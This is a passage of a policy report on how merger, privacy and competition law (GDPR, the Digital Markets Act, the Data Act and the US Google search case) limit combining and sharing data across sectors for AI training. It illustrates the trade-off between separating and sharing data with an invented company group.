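Nobody has measured what share of cross-sector data came from mergers. By a rough count, six leading AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpacexAI) have 15 well-known services that can supply them with data. They built eight of these: Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Google Search, Gemini, Facebook, Bing and Grok. They or their owners bought the other seven: YouTube, Instagram, WhatsApp, LinkedIn, GitHub, X and Cursor. All seven purchases were large enough for review somewhere, and no authority blocked any of them. X later changed hands twice inside Musk's group, probably without a review.

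These are mostly neighbouring digital services. For businesses further apart, the share is lower:

| Owner | Business | How the owner got it |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Payments | Built |
| Alphabet | Driverless taxis | Built |
| Alphabet | Fitness trackers (Fitbit) | Bought, after review |
| Amazon | Payments | Built |
| Amazon | Parcel delivery | Built |
| Amazon | Clinics (One Medical) | Bought, after review |
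| SpaceX | Satellite internet | Built |
| SpaceX | Social network (X) | Bought from a company under common control |

Authorities reviewed the purchase of two of the eight, or three counting Musk's original purchase of Twitter. The list is short and hand-picked, so a longer list could give a different fraction. Amazon's purchase of One Medical in 2023 is the closest real equivalent to the invented group's purchase of its clinics. The FTC investigated it but didn't sue before the deadline.

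A 2021 FTC study found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 acquisitions worth more than $1 million between 2010 and 2019 that they did not have to report to antitrust agencies. Some of these deals surely brought in data, but the study doesn't show how much.

Counting acquired services also overstates how much data the acquisitions transferred. Instagram had about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012 and about 3 billion by late 2025, so Facebook collected most of Instagram's data after the purchase. Blocking the purchase would have stopped Facebook from collecting this later data, but the authority would have had to foresee Instagram's growth.

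A merger authority would also have had to foresee how the data would be used. Six of the seven purchases took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter about a month earlier, before he founded xAI.

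## Rules on combining and sharing data without a merger

Companies that combine data by growing, changing their terms or signing contracts avoid merger review, but privacy law and competition law still apply to them. Some of these laws limit which records a company may combine, and others require it to share data with its rivals.

### Purpose limitation in EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies of any size that handle personal data. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company has to state why it is collecting personal data. It may reuse the data only for compatible purposes, unless people consent or a specific law allows more. Compatibility depends on how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how the company got the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people and what safeguards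 are in place.

The invented group's payments firm could probably train a fraud detector on past payments, because checking payments for fraud is part of handling them. But sending clinic files to the payments firm so that it can predict insurers' costs is very different from treating patients, and it could raise the patients' premiums. The GDPR also gives medical records extra protection, so the group would almost certainly need patients' explicit consent. Common ownership doesn't change this, because the GDPR has no general exemption for sharing data within a group.

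If 20% of the 1.5 million people the two firms have in common agreed, the group would have 300,000 linked records. For an illness that affects one person in a hundred, that means 3,000 cases, compared with 15,000 if everyone agreed. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would make the predictions less reliable for everyone else.

Purpose limitation is harder to apply to general models, because a developer can't list in advance everything people will use them for. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that developers may train on personal data without consent when they have a legitimate interest that requires the data and people's rights do not outweigh it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR, along with a right to object. The proposal would also allow small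 amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set despite a developer's efforts to avoid them, but it would not give a clinic chain general permission to train on its patients' files.

None of this covers the haulage firm's engine readings, because they aren't about people. Data from factory machines usually fall outside the GDPR too, unless a company can connect them to a particular worker or driver. Privacy law therefore restricts the group's most promising combination, the linked payment and medical records, but lets the group add the lorry data, which would probably contribute little.

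### The German case against Facebook

In February 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to change its terms. Under the existing terms, people could use the social network only if they let the company combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other companies' websites and apps. The authority considered this an abuse of a dominant position, since users had no comparable network to switch to. Facebook replied that enforcing privacy law was not a competition authority's job.

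The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the authority in July 2023. It said a competition authority may consider whether a dominant firm has broken the GDPR, but must cooperate with the privacy regulators and can't contradict their decisions. Users of a dominant service can still give valid consent, but the company has to prove they gave it freely. They must be able to keep using the service even if they refuse data uses it doesn't need. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without those uses, for which it can charge an appropriate fee if necessary. The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, after Meta gave users more control over whether it combined their data.

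A German law of 2021 goes further by letting the authority designate firms of "paramount significance for competition across markets", partly because of their access to data, and then limit how they combine data from different services. Google, one of the designated firms, promised in 2023 to give users a choice about combining data across more than 25 of its services. This law probably comes closest to recognising the cross-sector claim, because the authority doesn't have to show that a firm is dominant in a particular market, but it covers only a handful of digital companies.

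### Consent under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, which the European Commission designates for particular "core platform services", such as search engines, social networks and operating systems. By May 2024 it had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs users' consent to combine personal data from a core platform service with personal data from its other services or from other companies, or to use such data in a separate service. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose within a year.

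In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule. Meta had asked users of Facebook and Instagram either to let it combine their data for personalised advertising or to pay a monthly fee. The Commission decided that Meta should have offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. Meta later agreed to offer EU users advertising based on less of their data, starting in January 2026.

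Article 5(2) applies only if one of the two datasets comes from a core platform service, which leaves a gap for data from unrelated sectors. Alphabet would need consent under it to combine search records with Fitbit data, but not to combine Fitbit data with journey records from its driverless taxis, because neither of those is a core platform service. The GDPR would still apply.

It is also unclear whether training a model counts as combining data. In May 2025, a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, reasoning that Meta was not combining data in the sense of Article 5(2) because it was not matching one person's data across the two services. This was a provisional ruling in urgent proceedings, and the court had no time to consult the Commission. If other courts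 agree, the rule will restrict building profiles by linking data about the same people, but not pooling text from several services to train a general model.

The Commission and the European Data Protection Board published draft joint guidelines in October 2025 on how the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the GDPR interact, including what makes consent valid under Article 5(2) of the DMA. Such guidance helps companies that would otherwise answer to two regulators about the same consent screen.

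### What the Google search case found about data

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine. The payments brought Google more searches, and it learned from people's clicks which results were useful. The improved results attracted more users.

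The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September gives figures for the resulting advantage. People entered nine times as many searches on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's ranking systems used 13 months of data on searches and clicks, as much as Bing collects in over 17 years. Over one week, people typed 3.7 million different phrases into Google and Bing, 93% of them only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Rare phrases account for about a third of all searches, and a search engine that has rarely or never received a phrase has less evidence of what people want.

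Some of the evidence suggests that more data brings diminishing returns. RankEmbed, a newer Google ranking model, gave better results than earlier models after training on a hundredth as much data. A study cited in the opinion estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8% and change Bing's market share by only about 1%. But the study covered desktop computers, where Bing is already fairly good, and Mehta thought the gain might be larger on phones. He also expected smaller search engines to benefit more.

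Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI, but he found little evidence that its search data had made its AI better. Google doesn't pretrain its Gemini models on records of searches and clicks. It considered doing so but decided the benefits weren't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't do it either. Google does fine-tune the model behind the AI summaries in its search results on some "Search data", but the plaintiffs didn't establish what kind of data this was or how much it mattered.

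This finding weakens premise 1 of the cross-sector claim. Search engines and chatbots have much more in common than clinics and haulage firms do, and Google could test the combination privately at any time. Its decision does not show whether other data would help, or whether search records would be more useful in fine-tuning.

Chatbots also use search engines to look things up before they answer, a technique called grounding, because a model has no information about events after its training. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. Quality problems with other search providers led OpenAI to build its own index of the web. A developer can therefore depend on a rival's search engine even if the rival's records of searches and clicks would add little to the developer's training data.

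### The data Google has to share

The court banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with "qualified competitors" over six years, but it refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement.

| Data | Does Google have to share them? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information about web pages in its search index | Yes, once | Rivals can use it to build and update their own index |
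| Searches, results and clicks behind two ranking systems | Yes, at least twice, up to a limit | Google gained them partly through its illegal contracts |
| Training data for Gemini models | No | No proof that search data gave Google's AI an advantage |
| Its database of facts about people, places and things | No | Clicks and searches play little part in building it |
| Advertising data | No | No proof that sharing them would increase competition |

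The second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, issued on 5 December, explains who can receive the data. A qualified competitor must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and plan to compete in search or search advertising, or with companies that do. It must show every year that it still qualifies. Developers of AI chatbots are eligible, and Mehta named OpenAI as one company that would easily be recertified.

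Competitors can't sell the data or pass them on without permission. They may use the data to improve their algorithms, but only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. An AI developer could apparently train on Google's click records to improve how its chatbot finds information, even though Google doesn't have to share the data it trains Gemini on.

Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that sharing would reduce Google's reward for innovating and let rivals copy instead of inventing. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, expected rivals to invest anyway, because a copy of Google would attract few users. She also expected stronger rivals to push Google to improve. Because of Murphy's concern, Mehta limited how often Google has to share, but he thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing in search.

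Privacy is a harder problem because the rare searches that rivals most need are also the ones most likely to identify someone. The court expects the records to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after Google applies safeguards. Under a similar duty in the Digital Markets Act, Google has to give other search engines anonymised data on fair terms. Google left out any search that fewer than 30 signed-in users had made in the previous 13 months, and the search engine DuckDuckGo complained that this removed about 99% of distinct searches. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether chatbot providers can ask for it.

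Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticised the American remedies for leaving in place the payments at the centre of the case. The enforcers made the same point on appeal, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. Google wants the appeal court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies, where Google accuses the enforcers of demanding more than the order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

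About six years after the lawsuit began, its outcome is still uncertain. If a court had to decide who should have the best AI, the ranking of the leading developers could easily change before it ruled.

### Access to device data and health records

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers personal and non-personal data from connected devices such as cars, lorries and factory machines. A device's user, which can be a company, has a right to the data the device generates and can tell whoever holds them, often the manufacturer, to pass them on to another company. The recipient may have to pay reasonable compensation and can't use the data to make a competing device. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data itself.

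The haulage firm is the user of its lorries, so it can get their engine readings from the manufacturer and send them to an AI developer to train a model that predicts breakdowns. Gatekeepers such as Google can't receive data this way. Bus companies could exercise the same right and pool their readings with the haulage firm's, without any of the companies having to buy another. The research on machine data found that pooling can work well when the equipment is similar.

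From March 2029, another EU law will require clinics to make many kinds of health records available to approved applicants for purposes that include training AI. Applicants will work on the records inside a secure system and won't receive names. Patients can opt out, and the law forbids using the records to exclude people from insurance. The invented group's rivals could then train on its clinics' records without buying a clinic, but they would struggle to link those records to payments because they wouldn't know whose they were.

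### When refusing to share is an abuse

A dominant company may have to share data even if no special law requires it. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids abuse of a dominant position, and on 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on abuses that shut out competitors. According to the European Commission's *La Commission adopte les lignes directrices de l'UE sur les pratiques d'éviction* (2026), the guidelines cover how to establish dominance, including in ecosystems, and conduct such as exclusive agreements and refusal to supply. A dominant firm can justify its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary or that customers gain more than they lose.

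An unlawful refusal to supply is difficult to prove. Under a 1998 judgment about newspaper deliveries, a rival generally has to show that it can't do without what the firm refuses to supply, that the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the rival, and that the firm has no good reason to refuse. The Court of Justice relaxed this test in 2025 for platforms that a company built for others to use, but a private archive of medical files isn't such a platform. A rival that can get similar files from another clinic chain would probably lose.

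The law on abuse of dominance can apply to AI training more directly when a firm takes data on unfair terms. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for its AI on unfair terms while barring rival developers from training on YouTube. The case concerns Google's bargaining power over content owners, and the Commission doesn't need to show that combining the two sources makes Gemini better.

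### Separation against sharing

An authority that worries about a combined dataset can require the owner to keep its parts separate, as the Commission did with Fitbit's data, or to share it. Separation keeps a strong firm from getting stronger, but nobody gets the benefit of combining the data. Sharing keeps that benefit and extends it to other companies, but more companies then hold people's records, and owners have less reason to collect data.

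The earlier example of predictions for insurers shows how large the difference can be. Each shopping record is worth €1.20 to a firm without medical files and €1.80 to a firm with them. A challenger has to pay €50,000 a year to enter. Suppose sharing the files is lawful and free.

| Rule for the medical files | Payments firm earns from the records | Challenger earns, before its entry cost | Firms serving insurers |
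|---|---|---|---|
| The group uses them alone | €405,000 | Would earn €20,000, so stays out | One |
| Nobody uses them | €80,000 | €80,000 | Two |
| Both firms use them | €180,000 | €180,000 | Two |

Separation and sharing both bring in the challenger, but only sharing gives insurers the better predictions. Suppose preparing the files costs the group €150,000 a year. If only the group can use them, they add €325,000 to its earnings, so it prepares them. If it has to share them for free, they add only €100,000, so it doesn't. A €60,000 fee from the challenger would make the work worthwhile again and still leave the challenger €70,000 after its entry cost. A sharing rule therefore needs a sensible fee, but a regulator who doesn't know the group's costs could easily set it too low or too high.

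The example leaves out the patients, who agreed to let a clinic treat them, not to let two companies predict their medical bills. Keeping their records separate unless they consent seems the better default, and allowing research access in a secure system could preserve some of the benefit. Lorry engine readings raise no such problem, so sharing them has little downside beyond the risk to trade secrets. A single rule for all cross-sector data would be too strict for engine readings or too lax for patient records.

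The GDPR is the main limit on the invented group. Neither payments nor health care is a core platform service, and the payments firm, with 25% of its market, isn't dominant. This could change if the group bought the developer of a chatbot with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the level at which the Commission usually presumes that a service is important enough to make its owner a gatekeeper. The Commission would also have to classify the chatbot as a core platform service, perhaps as a virtual assistant. The group would then need users' consent before combining their conversations with their payment or medical records.
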